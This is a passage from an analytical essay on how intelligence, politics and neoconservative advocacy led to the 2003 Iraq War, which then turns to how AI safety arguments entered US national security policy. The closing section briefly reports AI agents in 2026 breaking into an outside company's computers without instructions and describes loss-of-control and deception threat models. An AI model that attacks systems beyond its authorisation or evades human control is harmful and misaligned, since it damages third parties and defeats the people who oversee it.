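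The CIA replied that Iraq was demanding unusual precision and paying a high price, up to $17.50 a tube. But an American manufacturer had quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for less precise tubes. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* adds that engineers outside the CIA had another explanation, that inexperienced rocket builders would ask for great precision because they were copying a foreign design and did not trust their own skills. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused on the grounds that it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA took this as a cover story, and so as further evidence of a secret programme.

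On 8 September *The New York Times* reported, on the word of unnamed officials, that Iraq was seeking the tubes for centrifuges. Cheney cited the article on television the same day, and Rice said in another interview that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". Her statement went further than the CIA, which had told senior officials that other agencies disagreed.

In October the agencies set out their positions in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal summary of what they collectively believe. They wrote it quickly because Congress was about to vote on whether to authorise war.

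| Agency | What the tubes were for | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | Yes, and the tubes were "compelling evidence" |
| Energy Department | Rockets | Yes, judging by other purchases and activity |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Rockets | The evidence did not show it |

The majority had only "moderate confidence" in its conclusion. It thought Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it, though not before 2007. The government published part of the estimate just before the vote but, according to Kaufmann, withheld forty caveats and dissents until July 2003. Members of Congress could read the full classified version, but few did.

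In his State of the Union address in January 2003, Bush mentioned the tubes without saying that experts disagreed about their purpose. Powell acknowledged the disagreement when he spoke to the UN Security Council on 5 February, but said that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges. This was true if he was counting agencies, but the Energy Department's centrifuge specialists disagreed.

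Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported in March 2003 that the tubes were very unlikely to be of use in centrifuges. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991. It found that Iraq's rockets had been inaccurate, and that the engineers, who feared a demanding boss and had no time to find the cause, had ordered more precise tubes instead. This explanation left some details unaccounted for. Shortly before the war, for instance, Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes made at home. But the team also found that Iraq already owned 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, which would have suited centrifuges better.

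The Senate Intelligence Committee had similarly concluded in July 2004 that the information available before the war pointed to rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

### Error and pressure

Kaufmann blames top officials rather than the intelligence agencies. He argues that the officials knew what policy they wanted and chose whatever intelligence would sell it, and he cites dozens of complaints from intelligence officers, mostly anonymous, about pressure from Cheney, Rumsfeld, Wolfowitz and others. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the assessments, and reported that every analyst it asked had denied changing a judgment because of it. Neither kind of testimony is very reliable. The anonymous officers may have wanted to shift blame for a failure, and the analysts would have been reluctant to tell a presidential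 commission that they had given in.

The CIA formed its view of the tubes in 2001, well before the campaign for war, so pressure in 2002 cannot have caused the original mistake, though it could have discouraged the agency from reconsidering. But the commission had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence they received, and Rice misused it in her statement about the tubes even if no one had pressured an analyst.

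The Senate committee later took up that question. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel* quotes Jay Rockefeller, the committee's Democratic chairman, as saying that the government had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent". The committee's own conclusion about nuclear weapons was milder. In 2008 it reported that officials' statements had generally matched the agencies' estimates but had left out serious disagreements among the agencies. This seems a fair summary of what officials said about the tubes.

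Officials had less support from the intelligence agencies for their claim that Saddam was linked to al-Qaeda. Rumsfeld said in September 2002 that he had "bulletproof" evidence of a link. Other officials kept repeating a story that one of the 9/11 hijackers had met an Iraqi agent in Prague, months after the FBI and the CIA had told them it was unfounded. The government also kept secret a captured al-Qaeda planner's statement to interrogators that the group's leaders had discussed working with Saddam and rejected the idea.

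After September 11, Feith set up a small group in the Pentagon to reread old intelligence for links between terrorists and hostile states. Another of his units, the Office of Special Plans, prepared for war with Iraq. Writers, including Kaufmann, often use that name for both. Kaufmann says that Rumsfeld created the office because the regular agencies would not vouch for informants supplied by Chalabi's Iraqi National Congress, and that it passed raw reports straight to top officials. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2007 that Feith's office had acted inappropriately, but not illegally, by circulating its own assessments of Iraq and al-Qaeda. Like Team B in 1976, the officials in these units believed that the professionals were missing a threat, but they also worked for the people who wanted the war.

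The offices had much less to do with the weapons claims. The CIA itself was the main proponent of the theory about the tubes, and some of the bad reports didn't come through the offices. Nearly everything the agencies believed about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Some intelligence officers had serious doubts about him before Powell described the laboratories to the Security Council, but nobody told Powell.

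### What a reasonable government could have believed

Defenders of the war point out that Iraq had used chemical weapons, had hidden much of its nuclear programme until 1991 and had obstructed inspectors for years afterwards. After the 1991 war, American agencies discovered that the nuclear programme was much more advanced than they had thought, and did not want to be fooled again. Intelligence services in other countries also believed that Iraq had forbidden weapons. The commission accepted that this belief was a reasonable hypothesis. It added that only a handful of people around Saddam knew of some of his decisions to halt the nuclear work and destroy his chemical and biological stocks, so even excellent spies might have missed them.

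This is a good defence of suspicion but not of certainty. According to the commission, analysts became so sure of the hypothesis that they demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons. Officials then left out the remaining doubt. In September 2002 Bush stated as fact that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons, while the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a report then in circulation that it had "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was producing or stockpiling chemical weapons.

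Believing that Iraq had the weapons did not commit a government to war either. French and German intelligence services also suspected Iraq, but their governments wanted to give the inspectors more time. By early March 2003 the IAEA had visited 141 sites and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Chemical and biological weapons are much easier to hide, but Hans Blix, who led the search for them, reported that Iraq was now cooperating and that disarmament would take months. Belief in the weapons was therefore weakest as a defence of the war just before the invasion, especially for nuclear weapons, which frightened people most.

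*Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War* (Robin, 2013) argues that the usual story of deception is too easy. Robin finds it more disturbing that what Bush and his allies said was well within the normal range of national security argument, on the left as well as the right. Powell, for example, asked the Security Council whether it should take the risk of assuming that Saddam would not use his weapons one day. Inspectors could not answer that question by failing to find weapons. Once officials had made the mere possibility of an attack their reason for war, critics could prove a particular report false without refuting the main argument.

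### What Americans believed

In polls from late 2002 that Kaufmann collected, between 70 and 90 percent of Americans thought Saddam would eventually attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction. Support for an invasion fell from 74 percent in November 2001 to about 50 percent by August 2002, then rose to 66 percent in March 2003 after the campaign for war began. This suggests that the campaign mattered, since fear from September 11 was apparently fading without it.

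But some of the beliefs that helped the campaign existed before it began. In most of the prewar polls that Kaufmann cites, between 45 and 66 percent of Americans thought Saddam had assisted the hijackers, and the earliest of these polls came from the week before Cheney's speech. When a poll in February 2003 also offered a milder answer, that Saddam was working closely with al-Qaeda, 56 percent chose it and only 20 percent said he was directly involved in the attacks. Many people had apparently linked their country's best-known enemy to the attacks on their own, or had picked up the idea from officials' earlier remarks. The government then sustained the belief by mentioning Saddam and September 11 together without quite saying that he had caused the attacks.

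Steven Kull, Clay Ramsay and Evan Lewis examined whether such beliefs were linked to support for the war. In polls from the summer of 2003, they asked about three false statements: that the United States had found clear evidence of Iraq working closely with al-Qaeda, that it had found weapons of mass destruction, and that most people in the world had favoured the war. About 60 percent of respondents believed at least one. Support for the war was 23 percent among those who believed none, 53 percent among those who believed one, 78 percent among those who believed two and 86 percent among those who believed all three.

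This pattern does not show whether people supported the war because they believed that troops had found weapons, or believed it because they already supported the war. The polls also took place after the invasion, so they cannot show why people had supported it beforehand. Cause and effect are also unclear in the study's best-known result, that 80 percent of people who relied on Fox News held at least one of the false beliefs, compared with 23 percent of those who relied on public broadcasting. As Kaufmann notes, people who already held such views may have chosen Fox.

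### Congress and the press

The critics had good evidence, but few people with any power repeated it. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and according to Kaufmann, none of them questioned the government's claims about Saddam's intentions or his nuclear programme. On 10 and 11 October, 296 representatives and 77 senators voted to let Bush use force. Most Democrats in the House voted against, but the party's leader in each chamber voted in favour. After that, the two leaders could hardly criticise the case for war without calling their own judgment into question.

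Journalists usually build stories about a controversy around prominent opponents, and they now had few to quote. A study of two weeks of television news in early 2003 counted 393 sources in reports on Iraq. More than half were American officials. Only 4 percent were Americans who expressed doubts, and half of those were passers-by.

*Militarized Patriotism* (2007), an article in the journal *Security Studies*, argues that neither of the usual explanations, presidential power and public fear, accounts for this silence. On this view, opponents of the war lost a political fight before the debate about intelligence had really begun. The timing gives the argument some support, because Congress voted before inspectors had returned to Iraq. By the time the inspectors could test the government's claims, the members of Congress who might have changed their minds no longer controlled the decision.

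### The realists

On 26 September 2002, 33 scholars of international relations, many of them prominent realists, paid for an advertisement in *The New York Times* titled "War with Iraq Is Not in America's National Interest". They warned that war would force the United States to occupy a divided country for years and distract it from fighting al-Qaeda.

Two of the signers, John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt, also addressed the government's new question of whether Saddam would attack Americans. As *The Bush Doctrine and the Iraq War* (Schmidt and Williams, 2007) recounts, they argued that Saddam's record of starting two wars in thirty years was no worse than that of some of his neighbours. They noted that he had used chemical weapons on Kurds and Iranians, who could not retaliate in kind, but not on American or Israeli forces in 1991, who could. They reasoned that he would not give such weapons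 to al-Qaeda, because he could never rule out that Washington would find out and destroy him.

Mearsheimer and Walt argued that the United States could deter Saddam even if he obtained nuclear weapons. The argument was sound, and nothing since has given reason to revise it, but it was very hard for a politician to use. A senator who agreed with it would have had to tell voters, a year after September 11, to live with the possibility of a nuclear-armed Saddam.

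Schmidt and Williams think the realists had a more basic problem. Neoconservatives said that the national interest expressed the nation's values as well as its need for power and safety, and that a foreign policy without moral purpose would make citizens cynical and weaken the country from within. This let them connect the debate about Iraq to existing quarrels over religion, culture and patriotism, win allies among religious conservatives, and present their academic opponents as an elite out of touch with ordinary Americans. Realists were badly prepared to reply because many of them had for decades left nationalism and moral values out of their theories to be more scientific.

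The evidence for this account comes mostly from neoconservatives' own writing, which shows their aims better than it shows whom they persuaded. Kaufmann found that only small minorities told pollsters they favoured invading Iraq to promote democracy or to save Iraqis from Saddam. Moral purpose may have kept conservative activists and writers loyal to the cause, but most of the public seems to have supported the war out of fear.

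### The liberals who agreed

Moral arguments did win over some influential people on the left. *Bush's “Useful Idiots”* (Ryan, 2011) describes these "liberal hawks", who included the writers Paul Berman and Christopher Hitchens and the human rights scholar Michael Ignatieff. Many on the American left had distrusted military force since Vietnam. The massacres in Bosnia in the 1990s convinced the liberal hawks that American power could rescue people from tyranny, and they saw Iraq as another case for it.

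Ryan argues that liberal supporters of the war hardly looked at who had designed it and why. Neoconservatives had supported intervention in the Balkans too, but chiefly to protect the credibility of NATO and American leadership. Liberals who assumed that the government shared their aims had little reason to ask whether it planned to rebuild Iraq. They also treated opponents of the war as opponents of liberal values. Three other liberals, Michael Walzer, Todd Gitlin and David Rieff, had also supported the interventions in Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan but opposed invading Iraq.

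Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who had worked for Clinton, probably did more than any of the essayists to win over moderates. In *The Threatening Storm* (2002) he argued that Saddam was too reckless to deter, and at least ten members of Congress cited him to explain their support for war. In 1999 Pollack had written that containment had no better alternative. Most of the decisions he now cited as proof of Saddam's recklessness dated from before 1991, so Pollack had known about them when he thought containment could work.

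### The meaning of September 11

The political scientist Ronald Krebs thought that Kaufmann's account missed something, and the two debated it in *Selling the Market Short?* (2005). In *Fixing the Meaning of 9/11* (2007), Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz argue that soon after the attacks nearly everyone in American public life accepted Bush's description of them, in which evil people had attacked America for its values and the country was now in a "War on Terror". Americans had also been calling Saddam evil for a decade. A Democrat who accepted both descriptions could say that Bush should wait for allies or for the inspectors, but could not safely say that Iraq was irrelevant. That would have meant disputing what September 11 was about, at the risk of seeming to excuse the attacks.

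This explanation fits what leading Democrats said, since they mostly criticised how and when Bush proposed to act. It is less convincing as an account of what they could have said. Twenty-one Democratic senators voted against the war, and most of them kept their seats. Ambition and fear of losing the next election would also explain why others stayed quiet, and we cannot tell from a speech whether a politician had no argument or was afraid to use one.

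### The marches

On 15 February 2003, before the war had started, millions of people marched against it in hundreds of cities. The protests were among the largest in history. Bush replied that setting policy by the size of a protest would be like governing by focus group.

In 1958 a much smaller movement had worried Eisenhower and Dulles, who feared that continued nuclear testing would isolate the United States. Bush's officials worried less about isolation and had already said they would act alone if necessary. The marches also came four months after Congress had voted, when troops were already gathering in the Gulf and no national election was near. The marchers had the most influence where governments were still deciding what to do. On 1 March Turkey's parliament, facing a public overwhelmingly opposed to the war, narrowly refused to let American troops invade from Turkish territory. Later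 that month the United States and Britain stopped trying to get the Security Council to authorise the war because they could not find enough votes. The invasion began from Kuwait on 20 March.

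## Would the war have happened without the neoconservatives?

Shortly after the invasion, the columnist Thomas Friedman told an Israeli newspaper that he could name 25 people in Washington whose exile to a desert island a year and a half earlier would have prevented the war. He meant the neoconservatives. Historians can try to test his claim by asking what Bush would have done without them if the September 11 attacks had still happened and the rest of the government had been the same. They have not agreed, partly because they disagree about why Bush went to war.

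### Fear or primacy

Most scholars of the war's origins belong to one of two camps. The security school holds that Bush invaded Iraq because he feared another attack on the United States. The hegemony school holds that his government wanted to preserve or extend American dominance, and that Iraq's supposed weapons were mostly a pretext.

The historian Melvyn Leffler, the leading member of the security school, based *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023) largely on interviews with Bush's senior officials. He answered his critics in a roundtable on the book (McCoy 2024, *Introduction, Roundtable on Melvyn P. Leffler, Confronting Saddam Hussein*). Leffler argues that Iraq was a minor concern before September 2001. When the British ambassador visited Bush's advisers in Texas before the inauguration, he found that they saw Iraq as only a "grumbling appendix". In 2001 senior officials discussed ways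 of removing Saddam short of a full invasion, could not agree, and put the matter aside.

After the September 11 attacks, the same officials expected worse. Someone mailed letters containing anthrax that autumn, and the FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American government laboratory. American agents in Afghanistan also found evidence that al-Qaeda wanted chemical and biological weapons. Leffler argues that officials did not have to blame Iraq for the anthrax to fear that it might supply terrorists with something similar. The political scientist Robert Jervis likewise thinks that September 11 turned old beliefs about Saddam into a sense of unacceptable danger.

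Fear explains the timing of the war better than it explains the choice of Iraq. North Korea had a more advanced nuclear programme, and Iran did more to support terrorists. Saddam apparently expected the September 11 attacks to make Washington see him as an ally against Islamic extremists. A defender of the security school can reply that Iraq was the only one of the three with an unfinished conflict with the United States, and that it was much easier to invade than North Korea. But ease of invasion is a reason to attack a weak enemy rather than the most dangerous one, which brings the security school's explanation close to its rival's.

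Butt (2019) argues in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* that Iraq's weakness helps explain the invasion. He calls the invasion a "performative war", which a state fights mainly to impress others. In his account, a dominant power relies on a general reputation for strength to deter all kinds of challenges. The September 11 attacks damaged that reputation, and defeating the Taliban in Afghanistan was not impressive enough to restore it. Defeating Saddam would restore it, because he had defied Washington for a decade. If so, Saddam could not have prevented the war with any offer, because no bargain, however one-sided, would have shown American strength as a victory would.

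Rumsfeld's words give this theory some support. After the attacks, he said the United States had to prove "we're big and strong and not going to be pushed around". In a memorandum to Bush on 30 September 2001, he wrote that the United States would not achieve its aim unless the war significantly changed the world's political map. Butt also notes that in early 2002 American intelligence agencies did not rank Iraq among their five most pressing concerns.

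Others in the hegemony school, including Stephen Walt and Patrick Porter, think the United States wanted a kind of dominance in which it would spread democracy and free markets. Butt objects that the available prewar documents mention a stable, law-abiding Iraq more often than a democratic one. The historian Aaron O'Connell, in the McCoy roundtable, points to a directive that Bush signed in August 2002. Only one of its eight goals for Iraq after Saddam concerned weapons, and most of the others concerned rights and elected government. Leffler answers that Bush did hope for a democratic Iraq if he had to fight, but didn't fight for that reason. Bush's officials neglected the directive, which supports Leffler's view. They set aside little money for rebuilding Iraq and never settled who would run it.

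The hegemony school has trouble explaining why the war happened when it did. The United States was just as dominant in 1998, when the inspectors left Iraq, but it did not invade. This is a serious problem for Walt and Porter, but less so for Butt, who starts from the humiliation of September 2001. Butt's difficulty is a lack of direct evidence. Richard Hanania finds no "smoking gun" in his review of Butt's article, one of two introduced by Rovner (2019) in *Article Review Forum 110*. Butt's best evidence about Bush and Cheney comes from a journalist's book. He also relies on a military memorandum written in bullet points, and on remarks by Friedman and Kissinger, who were not in the government.

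The two explanations can be combined. An official could fear another attack and also believe that only a display of strength would prevent it. Leffler lists confidence in American power and hubris alongside fear. But the two schools disagree about whether Saddam could have avoided the war. Leffler thinks Saddam could have done so by cooperating fully with inspectors and cutting his ties to terrorists, while Butt thinks nothing Saddam did would have prevented it.

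### Closed records and interested witnesses

That disagreement depends on when Bush made up his mind. In September 2002 he asked the UN to demand that Iraq readmit inspectors, while American troops gathered in the region. His officials later called this "coercive diplomacy", meaning they threatened force in the hope of not having to use it. Leffler believes them and dates the decision for war to January 2003. Michael Mazarr, who has also written a history of the decision, thinks the government had irrevocably committed itself to Saddam's downfall by the end of 2001.

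In *Confronting the Iraq War*, Stieb (2023) sides with Mazarr, arguing that Bush's advisers were debating how to remove Saddam, not whether to. Rumsfeld and Cheney wanted inspectors to judge whether Saddam's intentions had changed rather than search for weapons, and Rumsfeld suggested that one or two inspectors would be enough. Cheney warned the chief inspector that "we will not hesitate to discredit you". Iraq could hardly have passed an inspection on their terms. Bush may have been more open-minded, but Stieb finds little sign that Bush expected the inspections to work.

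The records that might settle the question are mostly closed. Historians of American diplomacy usually start with *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published series of formerly secret documents, but it contains nothing yet on the invasion. Many use the papers on Rumsfeld's website instead. Brandon Wolfe-Hunnicutt complains in the McCoy roundtable that Rumsfeld himself chose those papers from about 345,000 items to support his memoir. Leffler replies that the government files he is accused of neglecting are not open to anyone.

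That leaves memoirs and interviews, in which people have reputations to protect. Wolfowitz told Leffler in 2010 that in 2001 he had worried about what Saddam might do years later. But in the week after the attacks, he wrote Rumsfeld a memorandum that treated Saddam as an urgent threat. The memorandum is better evidence of his thinking, because he wrote it before anyone knew how the war would go. Witnesses against the government have interests too. George Tenet, who ran the CIA, doubted in his memoir that weapons were the main cause of the war. He may be right, but that view also makes his agency's mistakes about the weapons seem less important.

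Even a single remark can support opposite conclusions. O'Connell quotes Bush telling his advisers on 17 September 2001 that he believed Iraq was involved in the attacks but that he would not strike it yet. Leffler points out that Bush said in the next sentence that he had no evidence. Bush could have suspected Iraq and still been cautious, so the full quotation weakens O'Connell's point without refuting it.

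Opening the archives may not settle the argument. In 2016 a British public inquiry into the war released many documents, including a message that Blair sent Bush on 11 October 2001. Blair had "no doubt" that they needed to deal with Saddam, and thought they could devise a strategy to carry out later. Butt reads this as agreement on regime change within weeks of the attacks. Leffler reads it as a loose timetable for pressing Iraq to disarm. The message shows that both leaders were already thinking beyond Afghanistan, but "deal with" could mean regime change or disarmament. It also shows that Blair, a Labour prime minister and not a neoconservative, already wanted to deal with Saddam.

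### The neoconservatives and their superiors

Some scholars consider the neoconservatives decisive. John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt call them the driving force behind the war. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, thinks the main purpose of removing Saddam came from neoconservative ideas. Andrew Flibbert agrees that the neoconservatives were essential, because they connected the September 11 attacks to Iraq.

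Leffler and Mazarr give the neoconservatives a secondary role. Mazarr adds that many of their assumptions, such as the value of American primacy and the universal appeal of democracy, were conventional wisdom in Washington. Butt thinks they only supplied idealistic justifications for a war about power. Frank Harvey, a political scientist at Dalhousie University in Canada, takes the strongest position among those who explain the war by security concerns, arguing that the neoconservatives made no difference.

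Neither Bush nor his two most powerful advisers on the war, Cheney and Rumsfeld, was a neoconservative. The political scientists Jane Cramer and Edward Duggan studied the three men's careers and found that they were consistent hard-liners who had never shown much concern for democracy or human rights abroad. Daalder and Lindsay similarly describe Cheney and Rumsfeld as assertive nationalists. All three outranked the neoconservatives Wolfowitz, Libby and Feith, and could have had their own reasons for wanting a war with Iraq.

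But advisers don't have to convert a superior to influence him. A nationalist who wanted to make an example of somebody could adopt a neoconservative's choice of enemy and ignore the rest of his ideas. The historian Justin Vaïsse notes that in 2003 Cheney had 30 copies of Kristol's magazine, *The Weekly Standard*, delivered to the White House every week. That shows an interest in neoconservative writing, though by then Cheney hardly needed persuading. Robert Kagan has said that one can understand the war without reference to neoconservative doctrine. He knew the movement well, but he also had a reason to play down its part in a war that had gone badly.

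Some early critics went much further and said a "cabal" had captured the president. Senator Joseph Biden, who had voted to authorise the war, said in July 2003 that the neoconservatives seemed to have captured Bush's "heart and mind". Harvey (2012), in *Author's Response to H-Diplo*, observes that this story suits both parties. Democrats can avoid responsibility for a war that many of them supported, and Republicans can say that a faction hijacked their foreign policy.

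The cabal story is also bad history. A cabal works in secret, while the neoconservatives signed open letters, wrote articles and testified to Congress. They didn't control the government either. Bush went to Congress and the UN against the advice of officials who wanted to act alone. The story also leaves out hundreds of legislators, liberal writers and the British government, who backed the war for their own reasons.

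The argument that neoconservatives caused the war has an antisemitic version, in which Jewish officials took the United States to war on Israel's behalf. This version treats the ancestry of some neoconservatives as proof of their motives. But other campaigners for the war, such as Bolton, were not Jewish, and Bush, Cheney, Rumsfeld, Powell and Rice, who held the highest offices, were all Christians. It also treats American Jews as a bloc, although polls found them less supportive of the war than Americans in general.

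Mearsheimer and Walt's argument about an "Israel lobby" is a different kind of claim. They describe organisations that lobby openly, as many others do, and expressly deny that these organisations form a conspiracy. Their claim can be tested against evidence, and Butt thinks the evidence counts against it because Cheney, Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz were not reluctant to fight and did not need anyone outside the government to push them.

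### President Gore

Harvey argued that there would probably have been a war under Al Gore, the Democrat who narrowly lost the 2000 election. If he is right, the war did not require neoconservatives in office. He made the case in a paper that Dalhousie University (2009) reported on, then developed it in his book *Explaining the Iraq War* (2011).

Harvey notes that Gore, as a candidate in April 2000, said it was American policy "to see Saddam Hussein gone". His running mate, Joe Lieberman, and most of his likely advisers held similar views. Harvey argues that after September 11 no president could have ignored a hostile state that had gone almost three years without inspections. Gore would have been especially vulnerable politically, because he was vice president when the inspectors left.

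The rest of the argument is about momentum. Saddam would not readmit inspectors without a believable threat of force, so Gore would have needed a vote in Congress, a UN resolution and troops in the Gulf. The intelligence would have been much the same, since Tenet had run the CIA under Clinton too. Saddam would still have cooperated too little and too late. After his capture he told interrogators that he had wanted Iran and Israel to think he might still have forbidden weapons, and he had not believed that the Americans would fight a ground war. In March 2003 the inspectors still had 175 pages of unresolved questions about Iraq's weapons. With an army waiting and his credibility at stake, Gore would have gone to war as Bush did.

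Harvey says that Gore would not have needed the worst intelligence claims, about aluminium tubes and a link with al-Qaeda, to justify going to the UN, because most politicians in both parties already believed that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons. Each step Harvey describes was also popular at the time, which makes the path to war look less like the work of one faction.

Harvey's critics doubt that Gore would have started down that path. Nexon finds the Gore argument very difficult to sustain. In a comment on Nexon's post, Saunders (2013), a political scientist who studies how presidents' beliefs affect military interventions, points out that Democrats were reacting to an agenda that Bush had set. It is harder to imagine them setting it themselves. The public might rally to a war that a president proposed even if it had not demanded one. Richard Ned Lebow, who reviewed Harvey's book,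 adds that public concern about Iraq was itself a product of the administration's campaign.

Harvey replies that officials of both parties had been warning about Iraq's weapons through three administrations, and that support for Bush rose when he turned to diplomacy. But support for an invasion had been falling before the government began campaigning for one, so a president who said little about Iraq would probably not have faced growing pressure to attack it.

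Butt also thinks that Gore would have felt pressure to fight, and sees no significant split between the parties. Hanania answers that about 97 percent of Republicans in Congress voted to authorise force, but only 43 percent of Democrats did. The vote is good evidence that Democrats were less eager for war, but they were voting on a request from a Republican president, and more of them might have supported the same request from Gore.

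Gore's own beliefs could have kept him from invading. Saunders distinguishes presidents who want to change how another country is governed from those who care only about how it behaves abroad. Bush had campaigned against nation-building and could imagine a quick war. Gore took nation-building seriously, so he would have expected a long and difficult occupation and might have decided that the war was not worth fighting. In a speech in September 2002 he warned that Bush's course on Iraq could seriously damage the fight against terrorism. But he also supported a new UN resolution and said that Saddam had hidden chemical and biological weapons, so part of the speech supports Harvey's argument.

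Harvey makes a good case that Gore would have confronted Saddam, but a much weaker one that he would have invaded. Even if Gore had done everything Harvey expects until the inspectors were back in Iraq, he could then have said that the troops he sent to get inspections had succeeded, and given the inspectors the extra time they wanted. Saunders thinks that Gore might have won over other leading politicians to such a policy, and cites research suggesting that voters forgive a president who backs down and explains why.

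Even if Gore would not have invaded Iraq, that would not prove that the neoconservatives caused the war. A Gore victory would have kept Bush, Cheney and Rumsfeld out of office along with Wolfowitz, Libby and Feith. If Harvey is right that Gore would also have gone to war, the war did not require neoconservatives in office. If he is wrong, the reason could be the absence of Bush, Cheney or Rumsfeld rather than the absence of the neoconservatives.

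### The target, the plan and the decision

Friedman's desert island thought experiment is a better test because it leaves Bush, Cheney and Rumsfeld in place. Many scholars on both sides could probably accept the modest claim that the neoconservatives supplied the target and the plan, but that the decision to go to war resulted from the September 11 attacks and the president's own choice. Some parts of this claim are better supported than others.

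The part about the decision is well supported. By January 2001 Congress had passed an act supporting regime change and several advocates of the policy were about to take office, yet no war followed before September 11. On 24 April 2001 a Pentagon aide sent Wolfowitz an eight-page paper called "A Strategy to Liberate Iraq". It proposed giving Chalabi's Iraqi National Congress anti-tank missiles and backing its fighters with American air strikes. O'Connell cites the paper as evidence that senior officials wanted to overthrow Saddam before the attacks. Leffler answers that neither Bush nor his principal advisers ever considered the plan. Both can be right, in which case the paper shows how little the advocates could achieve in government without a shock.

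The same paper is evidence against the idea that the neoconservatives supplied the plan. Instead of relying on Iraqi rebels, Bush sent a large conventional army, using a plan that Rumsfeld worked out with General Tommy Franks, the regional commander. They set two goals, removing the regime and removing the weapons, and did not mention democracy. The neoconservatives had supplied an aim and arguments for it.

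The choice of target is harder to judge. After a decade of conflict with the United States, Iraq would have been near the top of any list of targets in 2001. According to Paul O'Neill, Bush's first Treasury secretary, Rumsfeld told a meeting on 2 February 2001 that "what we really want to think about is going after Saddam". O'Neill later fell out with the administration, which is a reason for some caution about his account, but it fits what Rumsfeld wrote and signed at other times. If Wolfowitz had been absent from Camp David that September, somebody else would probably have raised Iraq.

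But Iraq was so high on the list partly because people had campaigned for years to put it there. Bush grouped Iran and North Korea with Iraq in his "axis of evil" speech of January 2002, but Congress had passed no law in the 1990s calling for the overthrow of either of their governments. The comparison is imperfect because both countries would have been harder to invade and neither had recently lost a war to the United States. Still, the neoconservatives had led the coalition against containment. Jeremy Pressman, the other reviewer in the forum that Rovner introduces, suggests that domestic pressure for war with Iraq existed long before 2003 and needed an international event to set it off.

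The neoconservatives therefore probably mattered more as campaigners in the 1990s than as officials after September 11. In Friedman's hypothetical, they are exiled to an island in late 2001. But by then Bush was already asking Rumsfeld about war plans, and Cheney and Rumsfeld could have made the case for war without them.

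## How have AI safety arguments entered national security policy so far?

The advocates of regime change in Iraq spent years preparing a case that officials acted on only after a shock. People who fear disaster from advanced artificial intelligence have been making their case to governments since at least 2023. Something like a shock came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into an outside company's computers. By early December the American government had responded with a task force, a voluntary agreement, talks with China and some technical guidance, none of which legally requires companies to make their models safer.

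### Misuse and loss of control

AI safety advocates mainly fear misuse and loss of control. Misuse means a person uses AI to do great harm, such as by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Loss of control means a capable system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. An agent that attacks computers without instructions raises both fears, because it does what a hostile hacker would do, but without a person directing it.

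Governments heard early about both misuse and loss of control, but security agencies took up misuse first. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. His order listed three abilities that would make a model dangerous: helping non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. It gave the departments of Energy and Homeland Security specific tasks on weapons and critical infrastructure, but assigned much less work on loss of control.

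The most likely reason is that the government already had departments for dealing with weapons and hackers. Misuse is also easier for officials to describe as a threat because it involves an adversary, while loss of control has none except perhaps the system itself. Finally, misuse is easier to test for, since an evaluator can check today whether a model finds flaws in software, but it is harder to check whether a future model will obey.

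Some official plans still follow this order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, is revising its guide to handling computer security incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and "a possible Part B" on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

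### The extinction statement and the race with China

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced AI systems. The signers were attempting macrosecuritization, because they wanted to protect humanity rather than any one country.

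Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted the advocates' statement in a speech that October, a few days before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The speech is unusually direct evidence that an official was listening to them. At the summit, the United States, China and more than twenty other countries signed a nonbinding declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, but the companies chose whether to allow the tests.

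In 2023, people compared AI to nuclear weapons to warn of a danger that all countries shared. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, used the comparison to present AI as a race that one country had to win. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most mental work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted such a government project in an essay that June.

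One of the commission's members, Jacob Helberg, also advised the head of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces, so this proposal too had ties to commercial interests. Congress did not create the programme. In November 2025 President Donald Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but it aims to use AI in scientific research. Safety advocates were also adopting the language of rivalry. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors proposed that great powers deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

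### New names for the AI safety institutes

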